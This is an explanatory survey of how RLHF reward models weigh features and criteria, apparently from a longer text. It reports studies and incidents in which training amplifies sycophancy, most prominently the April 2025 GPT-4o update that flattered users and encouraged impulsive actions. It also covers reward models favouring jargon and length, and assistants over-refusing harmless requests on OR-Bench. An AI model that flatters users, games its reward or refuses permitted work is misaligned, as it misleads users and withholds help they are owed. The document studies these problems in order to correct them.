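Features occur together in ordinary data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated them by editing responses. The researchers studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote about 100 responses to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

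Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowdworkers for four of the features and three of the researchers for vagueness, because those questions were technical. The team compared these judgments with the preferences of four reward models, all trained on an earlier version of the Skywork preference collection. The table shows how often the human judges and the models preferred the version with the added feature. Its last two columns give the effect, in percentage points, of a correction described below.

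| Feature added | Reward models preferred it | Humans preferred it | Change in the models' preference | Change in disagreement with humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
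| Sycophancy | slightly less often than humans | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human verdicts and +0.36 with a reward model's verdicts. Three language models acting as judges erred differently, preferring the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

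Jargon is the clearest case of reward models favoring the wrong feature. In their training data, when only one response contained jargon, people preferred that response 54.4% of the time. But people rarely chose the version with jargon when jargon was the main difference between two versions. In ordinary responses, jargon probably accompanies expertise, and the reward models seem to have learned to favor the jargon itself. The comparison is imperfect because different people made the two sets of judgments and the edits used to create the versions may have exaggerated the jargon.

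The results for length and sycophancy are less certain because the human verdicts were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 100% when all three people chose the same version and 67% when only two did. Three people choosing at random would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so much of the disagreement between people and reward models on these pairs could come from chance in the votes.

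To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs where neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing response. They then trained the models further on the original winner against the edited loser. This lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Nearly all the improvement was on two features, jargon and vagueness.

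The added examples contain the feature only in losing responses, so they train the reward models to penalize it rather than ignore it. This is appropriate for vagueness, but the models already rewarded structure about as much as people favored it, and after the correction they rewarded it less. Disagreement over structure and sycophancy may have risen, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

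### Does the bias fade with scale?

If a reward model relies on length because length is easy to learn, more training might fix this. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using votes as labels. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% where the shorter one had. As training went on, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group and rose slowly on the second.

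The models' verdicts tended to correlate less with length and formatting as data and model size increased, but they still correlated with those features more strongly than the votes did. Some of this gap may not be bias, since a model's verdicts contain less random noise than votes do and can follow a slight preference more consistently.

As the models' style bias faded, their predictions did not improve on every kind of preference. On Chatbot Arena votes, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4's judgments, the loss soon stopped falling or rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that a conflict over style is the cause. When they added a separate style term to the predictions, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2, but more training data still didn't help. If voters like long, formatted answers, a reward model that gives style less weight will predict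 their votes less well.

### Small weights, large changes

Now suppose a reward model has learned the right weights, and that

reward = 0.9 × truthfulness + 0.1 × length,

with both features measured in standard deviations. Truthfulness is hard to improve because the assistant may not know the answer, but it can always write more. If training raises truthfulness by 0.2 standard deviations and length by 5, truthfulness adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the reward and length adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Length has a ninth of the weight of truthfulness and supplies 74% of the gain.

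This assistant has improved according to the formula. But the annotators' weight on length came from comparing responses of ordinary lengths, so it isn't evidence that they would still want extra text in a response five standard deviations longer than usual.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for this step. Under weak training pressure, the average change in any feature of the assistant's responses is approximately

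change in feature = β × Cov(feature, reward).

β is the strength of the training pressure, and the covariance is taken over the responses the assistant would already give to a prompt. If the features are uncorrelated, the covariance for each feature is its weight times its variance. The changes of 0.2 and 5 would therefore occur if the assistant's responses varied 15 times as much in length as in truthfulness.

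For a yes-or-no feature, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, training changes the share of responses with that feature by β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting), where p is the share that already agree. With the same difference in reward, training raises agreement about 13 times as much when half the responses agree as when 2% do. When training pushes strongly toward high reward, the averages no longer reliably predict the change, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

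Singhal and colleagues measured how much length contributed to the gains in reward from training. They sorted responses from before and after training by length into 20-token bands and calculated the increase in reward within each band. These increases made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length. It was 15% when they kept the assistant closer to its starting point.

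They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting assistant beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for an assistant trained with the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. But the longest of eight responses from the original assistant won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although those responses were longer still, so the judges weren't simply picking the longer response.

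*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training the assistant introduces more distortion than training the reward model. The paper scores each factor from −1 to 1 by how consistently the preferred text had more of it. For summaries of Reddit posts, people's highest priorities were matching the post's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594).

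To find the language models' priorities, the researchers asked the models to write summaries that would deserve each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's higher-scoring summaries were almost always longer (0.978). They also tended to contain more words that weren't in the post (0.472), which people mildly disliked (−0.167). The task is artificial, since a model asked for a bad summary may just write a short one. But when GPT-4o judged summaries instead of writing them, the rank correlation between its priorities and people's rose from 0.156 to 0.822. The two reward models in the comparison also matched people's priorities better than the assistants trained with them did.

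### The GPT-4o rollback

Developers often combine several rewards, and adding one changes the influence of the others. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

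OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the feedback reward by 0.5. If the primary reward has all the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2. If the feedback reward gets 30% of the weight, flattery changes the total by 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.01, so training starts to encourage it.

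OpenAI's tests before launch mostly missed the sycophancy. It had no specific evaluation for it, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. But the trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to reward the same behaviour as the new training signal. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not shown how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

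### Corrections that keep the single label

Developers can try to repair a reward model without asking annotators for anything beyond a single preference. To correct for length, they can balance the training pairs or split the reward into a quality score and a term proportional to length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does both. Splitting the reward, like style control in arenas, can remove credit for completeness along with credit for length.

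It is also unclear how much of the correlation between length and reward should be removed, since zero would be the right target only if length were unrelated to quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation from 0.533 to only 0.468, which was still the lowest of the methods compared.

Some developers have overcorrected for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong and a correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477). An older model ranked the correct answer first more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, ranked it first less often when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer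 above a verbose correct one.

Penalizing length during the assistant's training can also shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a penalty on each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

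Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already lowers reward models' scores. The shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer. The researchers prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes something useful, because the outcome also depends on the assistant being trained. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to make this distinction. They recommend training at least two different assistants with the corrected reward and checking the results for length, confidence and sycophancy.

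A reward model's bias towards agreeing with users is harder to correct than its bias towards length. Fein and colleagues edited the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response. They found the average difference between the activations for responses with and without a feature, then subtracted that component before scoring. This reduced the biases towards length and against expressions of uncertainty, with little effect on general accuracy. But with agreement, they could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for right ones or making the model worse in some other way. Annotators prefer agreement partly because they value accuracy, so a correction that treats all agreement as bias would remove some of what they valued.

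Instead of removing a feature, developers can try to keep the annotators' mixture of reasons from narrowing as training continues. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, do this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o infers why each winner in the original data won, choosing one of five options under each of five headings: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness.
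2. A classifier learns to predict these reasons from the prompt alone.
3. For new prompts, the researchers adjust the predictions so that each reason is as common as it was in the original data.
4. A language model turns the reasons into instructions, and the assistant follows them when it writes new responses for training.

The assistant's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark, rose by 7.66 percentage points, 2.11 points more than with a standard method of repeated preference training. Its responses also lengthened less than they did with that method.

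The method preserves GPT-4o's guesses about why responses won, so it can misplace credit just as a reward model can. If bold text decided a choice but GPT-4o attributes it to clarity, the assistant will get an instruction to be clear. GPT-4o must also pick a reason under every heading, even when one, such as harmlessness, played no part in the choice. Fixing the proportions could also suppress a legitimate change, since a batch of prompts with more medical questions should call for more caution. The experiment's original data came from UltraFeedback, so the mixture it preserved reflected GPT-4's scores, not human annotators' choices.

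## How do fixed weights, context-dependent weights and separate reward models compare?

The corrections described so far leave the reward model with one output. Developers can instead score each criterion separately and combine the scores using a rule they choose. The table applies six such rules to the answers about medicines, where A is accurate but badly laid out and B is friendly but wrong about the interaction.

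| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.0 | 7.25 | B |
| Truth-heavy weights (half on truthfulness) | 7.9 | 6.4 | A |
| Reject anything below 6 for truthfulness, then equal weights | 7.0 | rejected | A |
| Highest lowest score | 4 | 5 | B |
| Most helpful, if harm avoidance is at least 6 | 6 | 8 | B |
| Most helpful, if harm avoidance is at least 8 | 6 | rejected | A |

Equal weights favour B, the answer with the medical error. A wins if truthfulness gets more than about 29% of the weight and the other three criteria split the rest equally. The lowest-score rule also picks B, because it ranks A's 4 for layout below B's 5 for truthfulness.

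### One score learned from choices

The ordinary reward model has no explicit rule for weighing criteria. It gives each response one score, r, and annotators set the weights through their choices without stating them. A developer can only inspect the score or edit responses to see how it changes.

A score learned this way also has no fixed zero, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, which describes a set of NVIDIA ratings. The best model in NVIDIA's later project, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark. A developer who wants to set a minimum score, such as "at least 6 for truthfulness", needs ratings or labels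 with a fixed meaning, which choices alone do not provide.

Forcing annotators to pick a winner also hides cases where each response is better on some criteria. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people answer "incomparable" as well as "A", "B" or "equal". It extends the Bradley–Terry model so that the score for "A" is half the sum of A's advantages over B on each criterion, and the score for "B" is the negative of that. The score for "equal" is a constant. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the advantages, so it is highest when one response is far ahead on some criteria and far behind on others.

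With plausible settings for the constants, an annotator comparing the medicines answers would say "incomparable" about 93% of the time. If we replace B with response C, which is worse than A on every criterion, the annotator would choose A about 78% of the time. A developer could use the "incomparable" answers to find conflicts but would still need a rule to resolve them. Training is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves this way can have a convex loss for every answer, so training may not find the best solution.

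### Fixed weights

In fixed-weight aggregation, the reward is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is the score on one criterion and the weights are the same for every prompt and user. The developer sets the weights and can inspect every score that goes into the total.

HelpSteer2 is one of the few projects to publish its weights. About 1,000 annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict all five ratings. The table shows each criterion's weight in the 70-billion-parameter version and the standard deviation of its ratings. The last column multiplies the two to show how much the total changes when a response is one standard deviation higher on that criterion.

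| Criterion | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

NVIDIA found these weights by searching for the set that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better response, and then reported the model's accuracy on the same benchmark. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because there were only five weights to tune. But the balance between coherence and correctness was fitted to the benchmark's mix of questions, and a different mix could have produced different weights.

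NVIDIA trained assistants on only the first three criteria, with the same weights. An assistant trained directly on this weighted total by reinforcement learning scored 0.563 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, down from 0.603 before training. Correctness had the largest weight, but the assistant still got worse at it, at least on this test. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

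The simplest fixed rule is a plain average. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model with five outputs: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. Two language models graded the training responses from 1 to 5, and the reward is the mean of the five outputs, so a developer can see how much each contributed. However, a language model generalised the criteria from only 70 preference pairs, and they don't include harm avoidance, so a harmful response loses points only if the graders count the harm under another criterion.

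### When equal weights are unequal

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If we measure harm avoidance in the medicines example from 0 to 100 and leave the other criteria on a ten-point scale, equal weights give A 27.25 and B 23, so the choice changes from B to A even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Putting every score on the same scale helps, but a criterion's influence on the total still depends on how much its scores vary. In HelpSteer2, the weight on correctness is 1.8 times the weight on coherence. Because correctness also varies about twice as much, a typical difference in correctness moves the total 3.5 times as far as a typical difference in coherence. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so they act almost as one criterion. Together, they contribute about six times as much variation as coherence. These figures use the annotators'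 ratings, and the model's predicted scores may vary somewhat differently.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation would remove this effect but introduce another. Nearly all the HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. After standardising, a difference of two-thirds of a point on coherence would count as much as 1.3 points on correctness, only because few responses in the sample were incoherent.

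*Multi-Head ProbeRM* gives an example of equally weighted criteria having unequal influence. To test whether each output measured its own criterion, the study used a language model to damage 200 good responses on one criterion at a time, and people checked and corrected the edits. Every output fell most when its own criterion was the target, which suggests that the labels are meaningful. But the drops differed greatly in size. Damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, and these two drops alone would lower the average of the five scores by 0.36. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by 0.15 and every other score by less, so the average cannot have fallen by more than 0.15. The edits to clarity may have been more drastic, but a developer who assumes that a fifth of the weight gives accuracy a fifth of the influence could still be badly wrong.

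### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a user asks a question that has both innocent and dangerous uses, and the assistant can respond in three ways.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9 | 2 |
| Refusal | 2 | 9 |
| Partial answer | 5 | 5 |

The partial answer is on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on the other. Yet it never has the highest weighted sum. If helpfulness has weight w and harm avoidance has weight 1 − w, the full answer scores 2 + 7w, the refusal scores 9 − 7w and the partial answer always scores 5. At w = 0.5, the full answer and the refusal both score 5.5, and at any other weight one of them scores more. Changing the weights can therefore only switch the assistant between refusing and answering in full.

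A slightly better partial answer, with 6 on both criteria, would win for weights between about 0.43 and 0.57. A weighted sum can rank a compromise first only if the compromise beats every mixture of the extremes. An assistant that complied half the time and refused half the time would average 5.5 on both criteria, so it would score higher than one that always gave the original partial answer, even though each user would get either a dangerous answer or a refusal.

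The lowest-score rule does choose the partial answer, since its worst score is 5 and the others' is 2. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version to train assistants. It rescales all scores to between 0 and 1 and gives each criterion a weight proportional to exp(1 − s), so that a response's weakest criteria count most. This rule also picks the partial answer, and it resembles how hotel guests let one bad aspect spoil a stay. In the medicines example, though, it gives 33% of the weight to A's poor layout and 31% to B's factual error. B wins by 0.70 to 0.65, a bigger lead than with equal weights. Anyone using a rule that protects the weakest criterion still has to decide how bad a weak layout is compared with a false statement about drugs.

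### Weights that depend on the prompt

Accuracy matters more in an answer about medicines than in a birthday poem. To allow for such differences, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that sets its weights according to the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, they argued that safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, and a small one when the prompt asks for help with mathematics.

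They built ArmoRM in four steps:

1. Take an existing single-score reward model, trained on choices, and freeze it so that its internal representation of a response no longer changes.
2. Fit a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from this representation, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings come from eight datasets.
3. Subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.
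4. Train a small gating network, which reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

The reward is then

R = g₁(x)s₁′ + g₂(x)s₂′ + … + g₁₉(x)s₁₉′,

where x is the prompt, each g is a weight from the gating network and each s′ is a corrected score. The gating network learns from choices in ten preference datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss. So the people and models who made those choices set the weights, as they do for a single score, but a developer can see which weights a given prompt receives.

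ArmoRM has no single weight for truthfulness, because its weights change from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the inside of reward models, deliberately does not reduce ArmoRM to one set of weights, on the grounds that the result would be misleading. For overall analyses, it uses the plain average of the model's 19 outputs as an approximation.

ArmoRM gives both responses to a prompt the same weights, so for any one prompt it is still a weighted sum. It cannot apply a floor, and it would never choose the partial answer in the example above. The gating network can also assign the wrong weights. If it gave truthfulness too little weight on the medicines question, as it might for a request for friendly everyday advice, B would win.

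On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning, safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. Wang and colleagues credit both the separate outputs and the gating network. But ArmoRM also learned from additional data, and they report no version with fixed weights, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt-dependent weights helped.

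### Do ArmoRM's outputs match their labels?

An informal audit in 2026 tested each of the 19 outputs alone. An output passed if it gave the preferred response the higher score in at least 65% of pairs, with a clear statistical effect. Only one output passed on a set of 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on pairs built from HelpSteer2 ratings.

The failures on HH-RLHF are weaker evidence against ArmoRM than they seem. The sample mixed pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness with pairs they judged for harm, and in the harm pairs an accurate helpfulness score would often favor the rejected response. That may be why the helpfulness output was right only 43% of the time. The pass mark was also strict for this dataset. According to Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, even models trained on some older preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data, cannot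 predict more than about 70% of the choices in them.

A better test used HelpSteer2 pairs in which human ratings differed by at least two points on one criterion and by no more than one on the others. The verbosity output ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly, and the complexity output ranked 86% of the complexity pairs correctly, though there were only 35 of them. The names of these two outputs therefore seem accurate. The helpfulness output ranked only 67% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, and four other outputs did slightly better on the same pairs. With 200 pairs, a gap of four or five points could be chance, but there is little sign that the helpfulness output measures something the others do not.

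The audit found a correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness outputs, but human ratings of the same two criteria correlate just as strongly in HelpSteer2. The audit treats such overlaps as evidence that the criteria are entangled inside the model, though the model may have accurately learned ratings that were already entangled, whether because of a halo effect or because a wrong answer really is unhelpful.

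ArmoRM's combined score was right on about 90% of RewardBench, while the 17 component outputs that passed averaged 79%. A developer can trust the combined score more than the labelled outputs meant to explain it. Raising the weight on an output labelled "helpfulness" would change the model's choices, but perhaps not only by favouring more helpful responses.

### Separate reward models joined by a rule

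A developer can also train one reward model for each criterion and join them with a rule other than a sum. Meta did this for its chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety:

R = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15; otherwise R = helpfulness score.

Meta set the threshold and the tags, and both are easy to inspect. On the medicines question, A would win on safety if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky. Otherwise, B would win on helpfulness, provided both responses cleared the threshold. Neither model scores truthfulness separately, so the error counts only to the extent that it lowers the safety or helpfulness score.

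*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaces the switch with a constraint. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and researchers train a reward model, R, on the first set of judgments and a cost model, C, on the second. Training then aims to

maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below 0.

Annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe, which gives the cost model a fixed zero point that choices between two responses don't provide. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that the model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is zero. An unsafe response should have a cost above zero, and a safe one a cost below it.

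In practice, the algorithm maximises R − λC and adjusts λ during training. While the average cost is too high, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the average is safely below zero, λ falls. A constraint therefore also becomes a weighted sum, but the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the weight. Choosing that level is often easier than choosing a weight, since few people could say how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth.

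A model can meet a limit on average cost even when some of its responses are unsafe. If one response has a cost of −3 and another a cost of +2, the average is −0.5 and the constraint holds, although the second response is unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. The cost model can also be wrong, so the assistant may meet the limit according to the cost model's scores but not in reality.

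*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) compared this design with ordinary training on the dataset's overall preference. The assistants trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgments did significantly better on both criteria. However, their training also used safe-or-unsafe labels and a different objective, so we cannot tell which of these three changes caused the improvement.

### Weights that vary by user

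If annotators disagree because they weigh criteria differently, a developer could learn separate weights for each of them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this with the formula

reward for user u = e · V(w̄ + δᵤ).

Here e is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the response, and V contains a few directions in that space, which serve as criteria. The average user's weights are w̄, and δᵤ is how much user u's weights differ from them. V, w̄ and δᵤ all come from users' choices. A researcher can set every δᵤ to zero and see whether predictions get worse.

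Adding personal terms to the shared weights did not reliably improve predictions. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs each, the shared weights predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Setting the personal terms to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and limiting the test to users with more than 250 pairs made no difference. For new users, fitting a personal term from five choices each made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone. Personal terms also brought no reliable gain on PRISM, which has far fewer choices per user.

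Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal tastes if they existed. They simulated 60 users who often wanted opposite things. A shared set of weights predicted 52% of these users' choices, while personal weights predicted 91%. They also planted opposing tastes in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%.

The result seems to contradict Fradkin and colleagues' estimate that Arena users differ widely in how much they value accuracy, but much of that variation may be between one vote and the next, and only lasting differences between people would help predict their later choices. The null result could also mean that the frozen representation leaves out what people disagree about, or that the differences are too weak to detect in a few hundred choices. Eldagla and colleagues say they have not ruled out individual preferences.

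Eldagla and colleagues also found an error that had inflated earlier evidence for personal weights. The published code for LoRe, an earlier method, put brackets and quotation marks around only the losing responses, so the model could identify them by their punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

Even reliable personal weights would not suit every criterion. Letting users choose their own weight on layout or tone seems harmless. But a user who puts style first and asks about medicines might get B, which misstates the interaction, and few people who prefer B would still want it if they knew about the error.

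### Which design ranks responses best?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the cleanest comparison between ratings and choices, because annotators gave both for the same responses in the same session. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter base model and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
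| Ratings on all five criteria, combined by fixed weights | 92.4% |
| Choices, winner only | 91.5% |
| Choices, with strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7% |

The best ratings-based and choice-based models are 0.3 points apart, well within the margin of error for a benchmark of this size. Choices did nearly as well as ratings only when training gave more weight to pairs where the annotator had marked one response as "better" or "much better". That suggests discarding the strength of a preference lowers the score more than collecting choices instead of ratings does. Training on both gave the best result, which rose to 94.1% after a further adjustment, so each kind of judgment seems to contain information the other lacks.

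Wang and colleagues found that five separate ratings gave no better ranking accuracy than one rating of overall helpfulness. They add that a single rating is simpler to use, because the developer doesn't need to decide what happens when the criteria conflict. The comparison doesn't test whether separate ratings make it easier for a developer to diagnose or correct the model.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM*, a more recent paper, compares reward models of similar size. The last column shows how often each model matched the choices of professional teachers on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational software, where guessing would score 50%.

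| Model | Design | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | single score | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 19 outputs, prompt-dependent weights | 65.4% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| ProbeRM 8B | 5 outputs, equal weights | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% |

The single-score model and the model with equal weights both beat ArmoRM on all four tests. ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights were evidently not enough to make up for other differences, such as its older training data. The table can't show which design is best, because each model was trained on different data.

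A further experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of separate outputs. It replaced the five outputs with one, trained to predict the average of the same five scores from the same internal representation. Averaged over the four tests, the smaller version of the model scored 66.0% with five outputs and 65.9% with one, while the larger version scored 68.1% and 67.0%. Before training on the language models' ratings, the adapted reward models had scored 61.3% and 62.5%. Across the two sizes, close to 90% of the improvement therefore came from the extra ratings and a richer internal representation rather than from splitting the score. Separate outputs made the model easier to inspect without reducing its accuracy.

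*STAGE* compares designs by testing the assistants they produce. Tong and colleagues had a language model score responses on 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour and ethical compliance. In one baseline, the model gave a single overall score that took all 15 into account. A second baseline averaged the 15 scores with equal weights. The STAGE method starts training with one criterion and gradually adds the others, waiting each time until recent scores are steady or a time limit has passed. It combines the active criteria using the rule that favours the lowest-scoring ones. Another language model graded the finished assistants on 16 benchmarks.

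Two of those benchmarks come from OR-Bench, which tests whether an assistant refuses toxic requests and answers harmless ones that look dangerous. The table shows the average with and without these two benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen3-0.6B, all 16 | Qwen3-0.6B, without OR-Bench | Llama3-8B, all 16 | Llama3-8B, without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 39.3 | 40.7 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
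| 15 scores, equal weights | 39.2 | 40.9 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 40.3 | 62.9 | 60.6 |

The two baselines score almost the same, so averaging 15 separately scored criteria did not improve on asking for one overall score. STAGE beats both by more than five points, but the lead comes entirely from OR-Bench on the smaller model and mostly from it on the larger one. The lead could still be important, because OR-Bench tests the conflict between helpfulness and harm avoidance, where how criteria are combined should matter most. On the harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the smaller model scored 63.9 with STAGE and 5.5 with the single score.

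The advantage seems to come from the timing of each criterion rather than its weight. A version that kept the adaptive weights but dropped the stability checks and the chosen order of criteria averaged 38.1, slightly below both baselines. Adding the checks raised the average to 42.2, and ordering the criteria by difficulty raised it to 44.8. Tong and colleagues trained each assistant only once and used only automatic graders, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

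### What a single score still offers

None of these comparisons shows that separate criteria make a reward model rank responses much better, and a single score is cheaper to collect. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated every response on five criteria, and NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings. After this filtering, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap is partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, so there was little variation in coherence for annotators to agree on. Still, a model that scores each criterion separately has to learn some criteria from much noisier ratings than others.

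Running time is a weaker argument for using a single score. The larger ProbeRM produces five scores in one pass over a response, and it took 11% to 23% longer than single-score models on the full set of tests. Systems that write out a judgment for each response took several times as long as ProbeRM, and sometimes more than fifty times as long.

A single verdict can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. An annotator may prefer a response because it addresses the user's underlying worry, or because an example is unusually apt. A fixed list gives such a quality no weight unless it raises one of the listed scores. The lawyers who compared documents as a whole noticed differences that rubrics written by legal experts mostly left out, though length accounted for much of what they noticed.

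One way for a developer to keep that advantage and still gain some control is to learn a general score from choices and add a floor or a constraint for the few criteria that good style must not outweigh, such as truthfulness in medical advice. This would have rejected B while leaving annotators free to decide between two accurate answers. The floor needs labels with a fixed meaning and people who can notice the errors, but only for those criteria and on the prompts where they matter.
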